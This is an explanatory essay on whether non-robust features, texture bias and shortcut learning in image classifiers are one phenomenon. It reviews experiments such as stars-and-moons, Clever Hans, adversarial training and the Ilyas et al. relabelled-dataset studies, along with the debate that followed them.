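# Non-robust features, texture bias and shortcut learning: are they one phenomenon?

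## What does it mean for a model to learn an unintended cue?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "waterbird", to a picture. Nobody can fully specify what makes a picture a picture of a cow, so engineers do not write the rule by hand. Instead, they collect many correctly labelled pictures, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) until its outputs match the labels. The trained network often works very well on new pictures, but it may be using a different rule from the one its designers had in mind.

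The intended concept is the rule the designers want the model to learn, for instance that a picture counts as "cow" when there is a cow in it. A cue is a property of the input that helps to predict the label. Horns and the outline of the body are cues, and so is grass, because people mostly photograph cows in fields. A network that relies on the grass will label most photographs of cows correctly but will fail on a cow on a beach. Researchers have found classifiers that depend on backgrounds, surface texture, or patterns too faint for people to see. *PragMatch* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle pictures and text together, cites reports from 2022 to 2026 of the same problem in other tasks, such as answering questions about images and reasoning about diagrams.

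### Training by error reduction

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the standard procedure in general terms. Engineers choose a class of functions, such as all the settings of a network with a given layout. They gather examples, each a pair of an input x and a label y, from some source of data P. They also choose a loss ℓ(f(x), y), a number that grows as the prediction f(x) gets worse. Training then looks for a function f with a low expected loss, or risk:

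R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where the average runs over pairs drawn from P.

Training averages the loss over the training examples, because nobody can average it over every possible picture. The procedure repeatedly computes the loss on a batch of images and shifts each adjustable number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers then measure accuracy on examples they set aside at random before training. Those examples come from the same source as the training data, so this is a same-distribution test (the literature often writes "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed").

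The loss depends only on the network's answers, so two functions that give the same answers on the training images have the same loss, even if they compute different things from the pixels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with a network trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives images and labels but no information about what defines either kind of bird. If most of the waterbirds in the training images have water behind them, the network can also lower the loss by using the water to classify them.

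*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point more formally. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is, and calls a feature useful if that number correlates with the correct label. In the paper's model, a classifier adds up weighted features, and a feature affects the loss only through its usefulness. A tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". This model is an idealisation. The architecture and optimisation of real networks bias them towards some cues over others, but those biases need not match what the designers want.

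The class of functions usually contains many with close to the lowest attainable risk. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return any of several such functions. Some of these may capture the intended concept, but the procedure cannot pick them out. The same-distribution test cannot do so either, because it only supports conclusions about average performance on further data from P.

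In another, harder case, which they call structural, the unintended cue predicts the label better than the intended concept can, because it carries information that the rest of the image lacks. The function with the lowest risk then has to use the unintended cue, so choosing more carefully among equally accurate functions would not solve the problem.

### Stars and moons

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the purest form of underspecification, in which several cues, such as colour, shape and scale, each permit perfect accuracy on the training set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half a moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom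 right.

A person would sort these images by shape. A program could instead count white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars, or use the object's location. All three rules fit the training images.

A fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and had no difficulty with new images that followed the same placement. On 2,000 images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, which is about chance. A rule based only on location would also score about 50%, because a star placed at random lands in one of the "star" quarters half the time.

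The 2,000 images are a shifted test, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. Researchers often call such a test "out-of-distribution", or "o.o.d." D'Amour and colleagues mention two ways to construct one. The experimenter can apply a known transformation to ordinary inputs or change how the data are produced, for example by using a different instrument. Moving the stars and moons around is a transformation.

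To learn the location rule, the network had to combine the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Stars and moons both occur in the right half of the canvas and in the top half, so neither coordinate alone predicts the shape. The network's design probably made this easier, because a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel and nothing in it treats a star in one corner as the same as a star in another.

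Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image and, in their version, averages the responses over all positions. With the same data and loss, it scored 100% on both the training images and the shifted ones. This result does not establish that the network learned shape. The shifted images varied in location but not size, so a network that counted white pixels would also have passed. Geirhos and colleagues note that images with randomised size would defeat a pixel-counting rule. In general, a shifted test can reveal dependence only on the cues it varies.

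### Where shortcuts lie among decision rules

Any classifier, good or bad, implements a decision rule, a mapping from images to labels. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four classes, each contained in the one above it:

| Class of rule | What a rule must do to belong | A rule that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | Nothing | Answer "star" whenever the image has a white pixel |
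| Training solutions | Label the training images correctly | Memorise the 4,000 images and guess on all others |
| Same-distribution solutions | Also label new images from the same source correctly | Go by location |
| Intended solution | Also label shifted images correctly | (Going by shape meets every requirement) |

A shortcut is a rule that works on data from the same distribution as the training data but differs from the intended solution. It fails on changed data where the intended solution still works.

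This distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting. A network that has memorised its training images does badly on held-out ones, which is how engineers routinely catch overfitting, but a location rule does well on them. Collecting more held-out images would not help, because the location rule and the shape rule give the same answer whenever stars and moons appear in their usual quarters.

People decide which solution counts as intended, and the data don't contain that distinction. Geirhos and colleagues make this point and add that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people train models on examples instead. Designers therefore have to identify shortcuts by testing models on data that differ from the training data, and they can only test for changes they think of.

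Researchers have proposed formal definitions of a shortcut but have not settled on one, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a shortcut by the cue a model uses, not by its test results. It calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a property that is irrelevant to the intended task, and it says that a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious by this definition, as the one between location and label is in the stars-and-moons training set. This definition and one based on test results will usually agree, but they can disagree about a model that relies on an irrelevant cue if no test has yet disturbed that cue.

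### The rats and the horse

Animal psychologists met this problem long before neural networks existed. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle shades of colour on its walls. This was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story comes from a personal communication to one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

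The case of the horse Clever Hans is much better documented. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s as able to do arithmetic and tap out the answers with a hoof. A commission examined the performances in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans under varied conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1911). When shown cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of trials if the questioner knew the answer and in 8% if the questioner did not. In trials with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right total.

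At the exhibitions the questioner usually knew the answer, so calculating and watching the questioner led to the same number of taps. Trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer were a shifted test. Pfungst also made the suspected cue conflict with the right answer. He asked Hans to add three and four, held still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped fourteen. This is stronger evidence that Hans followed the cue than his failures alone, since a horse might fail in blinders merely because they upset him.

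### Three kinds of cue in images

The unintended cues that researchers have found in image classifiers look very different from one another. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a wide range of failures share one underlying phenomenon, but whether this is true of these cues is an open question.

Backgrounds are the easiest unintended cue to understand. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows photographs of cows in an alpine pasture, which recognition software labels correctly, and cows on a beach, which it misses or labels poorly. The grass is separate from the animal, but cows do often appear on grass, and a person who glimpsed a brown shape in a meadow would use that association too.

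Texture is a less clear-cut case, because it belongs to the object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and a standard network labelled the result "Indian elephant". Elephants have elephant skin, so a designer could reasonably want a classifier to use it as a cue. The objection is to a classifier that decides by the skin even when the whole outline is a cat's.

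The remaining kind of cue is invisible to people, and researchers found it indirectly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network had classified correctly and altered the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The network labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered by a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model give the wrong answer. The change has to be small because, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) points out, it isn't odd for a network to stop answering "panda" once the picture no longer resembles a panda. It also has to be chosen, by searching the possible small changes for one that pushes the network towards a wrong label.

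An adversarial example is an altered input, not a cue, but Ilyas and colleagues hypothesize a link between the two. They propose that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the label, that networks come to depend on these patterns, and that the small alteration reverses them. They call the corresponding features non-robust. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) instead blames the model's largely linear response to its inputs. The paper also concludes that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels, which applies to the grass and elephant skin cases as well.

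The same authors observed that ordinary training does not require resistance to adversarial examples, so anyone who wants it has to build it into the procedure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out a version of adversarial training that does this. Engineers first decide which changes to allow, for instance any change that moves no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. They have to judge which changes should leave the label the same, because the labels alone do not specify this. Training then alternates between searching for the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss the most and adjusting the network to lower its loss on the altered images. This reduces average error on the most damaging allowed version of each image, rather than on the original images as in ordinary training. A network that depends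 on a pattern that an allowed change can reverse will have a high loss, so the adjustments push it away from that pattern.

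## In what senses could these be one phenomenon?

Adversarial training targets patterns that a small change can reverse. Whether it should also make a network less dependent on grass or elephant skin depends on what these cues have in common with those patterns. Several groups of researchers have argued that they have a lot in common, but they mean different things by this.

### The unifying claim in its authors' terms

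Ilyas and colleagues write that classifiers trained only for accuracy tend to use "any available signal", including signals that make no sense to people. They call adversarial vulnerability a human-centric phenomenon because only people find some of these signals stranger than others. In a footnote they allow that adversarial examples may have other causes. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), who include three of the same researchers, extend the idea to image backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*. They observe that any correlation between images and labels can improve a model's score if it also holds in the test images. They distinguish correlations that people do not perceive from those, such as texture and colour, that people use but rely on less.

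A more general version comes from research on distribution shift, a systematic difference between training and test data. Researchers there usually say that models fail under such shifts because they rely on superficial correlations. On this view, the hypothesis about non-robust features is a special case, and an adversarial example is the result of searching for the worst possible shift. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes an attack as the worst-case shift among the changes an attacker is allowed to make.

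Geirhos and colleagues give the broadest account. They call many of deep learning's failures "symptoms of the same underlying problem", and their examples of shortcuts include both grass and fine patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. But they say only that adversarial examples can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning. Their paper opens with Newton's discovery that the tides, the planets' orbits and falling objects all obey one law of gravitation. That comparison sets a high standard, because Newton's law let astronomers calculate all of these from masses and distances, not just describe them in the same words.

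### One description, one cause or one remedy

The claim that these cues are one phenomenon can be split into three claims of increasing ambition.

The most modest sense is that in every case the model has learned a rule that fits the data but fails under some change that doesn't alter the right answer. This predicts that every failure involves a cue that helps on a same-distribution test and a change that makes the cue misleading. Grass and elephant skin are both such cues. Some adversarial examples may not fit this description, because they might exploit a quirk of the network unrelated to any predictive pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues cite one construction of this kind.

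However, the description is not very informative unless it specifies which changes count. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that no function can generalise to every possible distribution of data, so requiring this would make every correlation spurious. For example, even the outline of a cow is a bad cue in photographs of cow-shaped signs.

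A stronger claim is that the cases have one cause: the same properties of the data and the training procedure determine which cue a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues list four influences: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. For example, they say that the most common loss for classification tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If the cases do have one cause, a network's reliance on a cue should be predictable from general properties, such as how reliably the cue predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. A network should rely about equally on two cues that match on those properties, even if people can see one, such as a meadow in the background, and cannot see the other.

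*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) offers some support. It studies attacks that spoil a training set by adding small patterns to the images. Patterns that a simple weighted sum of pixels can tell apart were enough for an attack to succeed, and networks relied on them heavily even when they were too faint to see. So a shortcut can be invisible, and its simplicity may matter more than its visibility. But these patterns were planted, and natural photographs may not contain invisible cues that are as simple.

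Other researchers use one kind of cue to explain another. Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, argue that spurious correlation is the cause of adversarial vulnerability. Their example is a network that recognises the digit "1" by counting vertical edges. An attacker targets this cue because adding a few faint edges is much easier than redrawing the digit. They also built a toy dataset in which both a geometric shape and blocks of colour correlated with the label. An ordinary network learned the colour blocks, and attacks on it mainly altered those blocks. This demonstrates that attacks exploit a spurious cue when a network depends on one, but it cannot establish that attacks on ordinary photographs work the same way. *CausalAdv* (2021) makes the milder claim that spurious correlation between labels and image style is important for understanding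 the vulnerability.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, call this line of argument incomplete because they found that a spurious correlation can make a network harder to attack if the correlation still holds in the test data. They add that the spurious features in their experiments, mainly backgrounds, may not be the ones the other researchers had in mind. Both sides could be right, since "spurious" refers to imperceptible patterns in one argument and mainly to image backgrounds in the other.

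The most ambitious claim is that reducing a network's reliance on one kind of cue also reduces its reliance on the others. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, asked whether texture bias is a common reason for failures under distribution shift, image corruption and adversarial attack. Because textures repeat more than outlines do, their training method tends to switch off a network's response to patches that resemble their neighbours. They reported that this reduced all three kinds of failure. However, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

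Even if the phenomena had one cause, one remedy might not fix them all. If a network uses any available signal, removing one signal may make it rely more on the others. The statement by Ilyas and colleagues could therefore be true even if the one-remedy claim is false, and may even suggest that it is false. A single remedy could also work on two kinds of cue that have nothing else in common. For example, blurring every image would weaken both fine texture and faint patterns, whatever the networks' reasons for using them.

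### Two yardsticks

Part of the difficulty is that researchers define the kinds of cue by different tests. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature f so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Their condition for a useful feature is then

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where the average runs over the ordinary data. A useful feature is also robust if it still points towards the right label after the worst allowed change δ to each image:

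E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where the minimum runs over a set Δ(x) of allowed changes. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition.

Suppose a faint pattern makes certain pixels 2 brightness levels lighter in pictures of cats and 2 levels darker in pictures of dogs, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses a common limit that allows an attacker to change each pixel by up to 4 levels. That is just enough to turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern, so a feature that measures it is non-robust. With a limit of 1 level, the attacker could halve the pattern but not reverse it, and the same feature would be robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends partly on which changes people decide to allow.

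Tang and colleagues also object that it is circular to identify non-robust features using adversarial examples and then use those features to explain adversarial examples. This would be a serious problem if the definition consisted only of the second condition. But non-robust features must also predict the label on unaltered images, and experiments can test whether the patterns that attacks reverse do so.

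A spurious cue fails a different test, in which the images come from a new source but are not altered. For example, grass stops being a useful cue for cows when the new photographs no longer tend to show them together. In the notation above, f(x) is unchanged for any given image, but the average of y · f(x) falls because it is taken over different data.

This yardstick also leaves open which new source to use. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that authors rarely specify the source and disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. The most common criterion, failure to generalise, appeared in only 44% of the papers. Irrelevance to the task appeared in 36%, social or ethical harm in 28%, and being unlike what a person would use in 18%, and some papers used more than one criterion. Only 4% used the standard definition from statistics, by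 which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

Each standard can be expressed in terms of the other. Geirhos and colleagues treat adversarial examples as shifted data of a "model-specific worst-case" kind. They are model-specific because an attacker designs the images against a particular network, whereas images of cows on beaches are the same test for every network. The conversion also works in the other direction, by enlarging the set of allowed changes. Xiao and colleagues allowed an attacker to swap backgrounds and found that, for 87.5% of the foreground objects, some background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. A background cue is non-robust if swaps like these count as allowed changes.

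These conversions support the claim of one description, but they do not establish that a network that does well on one measure will do well on the other. Mouton and colleagues say that sensitivity to tiny adversarial changes need not imply sensitivity to other shifts. They tested this on five sets of medical images, using artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and altered contrast as the shift. On a set of tissue images, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.55% to 76.08% but raised it on corrupted ones from 24.89% to 45.78%. Adversarially trained networks did best on corrupted images in every set except the one for detecting pneumonia. The two measures therefore mostly agreed, but blur and noise are much closer to an attacker's small pixel changes than a move to a different hospital would be.

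In one experiment, Dunn and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was more robust than an ordinary one to fine changes in an image but less robust to coarse changes. They altered pictures by disturbing the inner layers of an image-generating network. Disturbing its late layers changes fine details such as the texture of a brick, while disturbing its early layers changes coarse properties such as the shape of a building. They measured how large a disturbance it took to make a classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance. For fine changes, the average was 7.4 for the ordinary network and 141 for the adversarially trained one, which had the same architecture. For coarse changes, it was 89 for the ordinary network and 33 for the adversarially trained one.

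### How the categories cross

A cue can thus survive tiny changes without being part of the intended concept, or be part of the concept without surviving them. The table sorts illustrative examples by these two properties, based on the definitions rather than on experimental results.

| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives tiny changes** | The outline of a cow | The meadow behind the cow |
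| **Does not survive tiny changes** | Fine detail in the fur | A faint pattern left by the way the dataset was made |

The meadow is the most important entry for the unifying claim, and there is good evidence that such cues are common. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) identified the five internal features of an adversarially trained network that best predicted each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Online workers then judged whether each feature responded to part of the object, a separate object or the background. In 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, they judged that the feature responded to something outside the object, and 357 classes had at least one such feature. These features remained important to the network despite adversarial training, although such training does not guarantee that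 every feature is robust.

The same study shows that a cue's place in the table depends on the class. The workers judged one feature, which responded to mountains, to be spurious for the classes "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", but essential for "valley" and "volcano".

Fur detail is a less certain entry. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) counts an otter's fur as a core cue because it is part of the animal. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) mapped which parts of a picture affected a network's output. An ordinary network responded to a dog's hair and the fine texture of an insect's wing, but an adversarially trained one did not. This suggests that adversarial training discards some detail that belongs to the object. Other researchers have criticised the mapping technique as misleading, though Itazuri and colleagues could not reproduce the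 problem. They also found that the adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one on pictures whose weak edges had been removed by repeated filtering, which also suggests that it relies less on fine detail.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, similarly distinguish robust features from two kinds of non-robust feature: those that respond to small parts of a meaningful pattern, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and those that respond to unrelated artefacts of the dataset. To test whether the first kind exists, they trained networks on data in which essentially only non-robust features predicted the label, then tested them on images rebuilt to carry only the features of an adversarially trained network. Accuracy was between 21% and 31%, compared with 10% or 11% for guessing. So at least some non-robust features are associated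 with robust ones, although the experiment does not identify noses or whiskers in particular.

Their scheme has no separate category for the meadow, because they were interested in what non-robust features are made of and assumed robust ones were mostly meaningful. Texture bias does not fit into a single cell either. It is a model's tendency to rely on texture when cues disagree, and textures can be coarse or fine, so only some will survive a tiny change.

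The table also gives a reason to doubt the one-remedy claim. Adversarial training discourages the use of features in the bottom row, including fur detail that a designer might have wanted the network to use. It does not similarly discourage the use of the meadow.

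## Are imperceptible features real signals or flaws in the model?

Adversarial training discourages a network from using any pattern that a small change can reverse, whether or not the pattern carries information about the label. Whether these patterns are informative matters for the claim that the three phenomena are one. If a pattern is informative, a network that relies on it has the same kind of fault as one that relies on grass to recognize cows. If the pattern is an accident of one network's training, adversarial examples are more like software bugs, and better training methods might remove them without giving up anything useful.

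*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes these possibilities as two worlds. In World 1, attackers exploit the network's high sensitivity to some property of the pixels that does not help to classify ordinary photographs. In World 2, attackers reverse features that do help. Much of the evidence comes from the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues and from the objections that other researchers published that August in Distill, an online journal.

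### Why accuracy favours a fragile cue

Ilyas and colleagues define a useful, non-robust feature as one whose usefulness, E[y · f(x)], is clearly above zero but whose worst-case usefulness under attack, E[min y · f(x + δ)], is below zero.

Suppose an image consists of two measurements, cue A and cue B, and its label y is equally likely to be +1 or −1. An attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.05. Cue A equals y in 90% of images and −y in the other 10%. Cue B always equals 0.01 · y, so it identifies the label perfectly, but its two values are only 0.02 apart.

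Cue A already has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, as the model requires. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the attacker can lower this by 0.05, to 0.75. Cue B has a variance of 1 only after it is multiplied by 100. It then equals y exactly, so its usefulness is 1. But the rescaling also turns the attacker's change of 0.05 into 5, so the worst-case usefulness is 1 − 5 = −4.

| | Cue A | Cue B |
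|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.8 | 1 |
| Worst-case usefulness | 0.75 | −4 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy under attack | 90% | 0% |

Anyone who selects for accuracy alone will choose B. In the simplest version of the model, the loss is the negative of the weighted features' average agreement with the label, so a unit of weight on A lowers the loss by 0.8 and a unit on B lowers it by 1. Adversarial training uses a different loss,

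E[max ℓ(C(x + δ), y)],

where C is the classifier and the maximum runs over the allowed changes to each image. A unit of weight on A now lowers the loss by 0.75, but a unit on B raises it by 4. Training therefore pushes the weight on B to zero, and accuracy on ordinary images falls from 100% to 90%. The loss of accuracy is unavoidable here, because B really is informative.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its worst-case usefulness equals its usefulness minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the allowed change and shrinks with the feature's ordinary spread across images, so faint cues are fragile because they vary so little. In the example, the spread is 1 for A and 0.01 for B, so the penalties are 0.05/1 = 0.05 and 0.05/0.01 = 5.

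Goh then looked for features like B in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. He broke the pictures of trucks and frogs into component patterns and found that the finer patterns were less robust but also less useful. No single pattern was both fragile and highly predictive, but adding up many fragile, slightly informative patterns did produce a useful, non-robust feature. Real counterparts of B may therefore be combinations of many weakly informative patterns, which would help explain why people cannot point to them.

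### Filtering the training data through a network

Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to filter them. To build what they call a robust dataset, they first trained a network adversarially. Just before its final layer, the network represents each image as a list of numbers, which the final layer weights and adds up to classify the image. The researchers treated these numbers as the features the network uses.

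For each training image, such as a frog, they picked another training image at random, such as a truck. They adjusted the truck's pixels in 1,000 small steps until the adversarially trained network's list of numbers for it was close to the list for the frog, and they labelled the result "frog". The adjustment should not change any features that the network ignores. Those features still come from the randomly chosen truck image, so they should not help to predict "frog".

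Finally, they trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The attacks in the table below were limited to a size of 0.25, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Training method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
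|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Original images | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Robust dataset | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Control dataset | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a much more robust network. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no component of the training procedure can be the sole cause of adversarial examples, because the same components gave a different result on different data. They do not claim that the data are the sole cause either, since some architectures might be unable to learn the fragile features.

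Later tests found much less robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, and let it change each pixel by up to 4 out of 255 brightness levels. A network trained on a robust dataset was only 12.37% accurate under attack. They concluded that robust features alone do not make a network robust and that some of the vulnerability must come from the model.

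### Training on labels that look wrong

The better-known experiment isolates the non-robust features instead. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and searched for a small change that made an ordinary network classify it as the target. They stored the altered image with the target as its label. For example, a photograph of a deer could be labeled "dog" while still looking like a normal photograph of a deer. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

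They made two versions of the dataset. In the random-label version, they drew each image's target at random. In the fixed-label version, the target depended on the true class, so they labelled every bird "cat" and every deer "dog". They did this for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine groups such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
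|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the alterations had only triggered a quirk of the original network, the new network would have learned features that don't help classify ordinary photographs. Its scores should then have been close to those from guessing, which are 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

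The fixed-label scores are lower but are stronger evidence. With random labels, the visible shape of a deer is unrelated to the label, so learning it neither helps nor hurts the new network. With fixed labels, every deer in the training set is labelled "dog", so a network that learned to go by shape would call every deer in the test set a dog. The fixed-label network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, even though it could have learned this easy, visible rule, which would have ruined its test score.

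Ilyas and colleagues found that the network followed the visible rule, for example by answering "dog" for a deer, on only 16.2% of test images. They then generated the alterations with an adversarially trained network, which should have few non-robust features to reverse. This time the new network followed the visible rule on 65.5% of test images and gave the correct answer on 5.8%.

Mouton and colleagues repeated the random-label version on their five sets of medical images. The new networks scored 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% at detecting pneumonia in chest images, where guessing would score 50%. Informative patterns of this kind evidently occur in medical images as well as everyday photographs.

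### Invisible signals in unaltered photographs

There is also evidence from images that, unlike those in the relabelled datasets, nobody has attacked. Researchers applied a filter that removes everything except the finest detail, leaving pictures that look plain grey to people. Networks trained and tested on these pictures classified 50% of ImageNet images correctly, with 1,000 classes to choose from. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the finding as a complement to their own. It shows that photographs contain predictive information that people overlook, but it doesn't show that attackers reverse the same information. Boosting the contrast also makes the patterns visible, so they are faint but not necessarily meaningless.

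Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone classified 10.0% of them correctly, and the adversarially trained network alone classified another 4.28% correctly. They attribute the ordinary network's errors on that 4.28% to non-robust cues that point to the wrong class. Filtering out fine detail let the ordinary network classify up to 31.8% of those images correctly. A stronger version of the filter cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the photographs that only it had classified correctly.

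Some of this contrast follows from how the researchers selected the images, because accuracy can only rise on a group where the network scores 0% and fall on one where it scores 100%. But cues that sometimes mislead are to be expected, since a useful feature is defined as one that agrees with the label on average. Cue A in the example above is wrong in 10% of images.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail of the misclassified photographs onto other photographs. The network gave the new photograph the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail misled it only in combination with the rest of the original picture.

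### Did visible features leak into the altered images?

The random-label result has a possible flaw, which Engstrom and colleagues explain with a simple example. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Once the labels are random, half of the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages zero for that label. An attack aimed at "cat" may push the feature up to 1.1 on the cats and −0.9 on the dogs. The average is then 0.1, and a network could learn to use this small correlation with the label. On ordinary photographs the feature is +1 or −1, so the network would do well without having learned anything non-robust.

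*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated how much robust features could contribute to these results. Goh trained a classifier using only ten provably robust features, taken from a simple robust model. After training on the random-label images, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so more than a third of the 63.3% in the original experiment might come from robust features. Goh calls this estimate a weak lower bound, because more complicated robust features could leak as well. After training on the fixed-label images, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-label result. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-label dataset with such leakage in mind.

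His result weakens any argument that rests on random labels alone. That includes the argument from the medical experiments by Mouton and colleagues, who did not run a fixed-label version.

Eric Wallace, another contributor to the exchange, suggested that the new network might just be learning what the old one had learned, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's internal settings. If it is learning the old network's features, that is the original hypothesis, because a network trained on features that did not generalise would not have generalised either. They give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels green pictures "frog". A second network trained on those labels will learn the same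 association, and it can learn an invisible pattern in the same way.

### Attacks that fool only one network

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an alteration designed to fool one network also fools others trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to separate networks learning similar non-robust features from similar data. They trained five architectures on the fixed-label dataset. Architectures that learned more from its altered images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

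Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples that do not transfer. He trained one network to attack and ten more that differed only in their random starting points. A standard attack changes the image step by step to lower the loss L(f, x, t), where f is the network under attack and t is the target class. Nakkiran's attack lowers

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

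where the average runs over the ten other networks fᵢ and y is the true class. The search therefore looks for a change that makes f answer "dog" while the others still answer "deer".

This worked on 98.6% of attempts, compared with 99.6% for the standard attack. But Nakkiran's examples fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while standard ones did so 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment. A network trained on his examples classified 2.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly and followed the visible rule on 75.9%. A network trained on standard examples classified 23.7% correctly. So there are adversarial examples that contain almost nothing a new network can learn from, and they are not hard to find.

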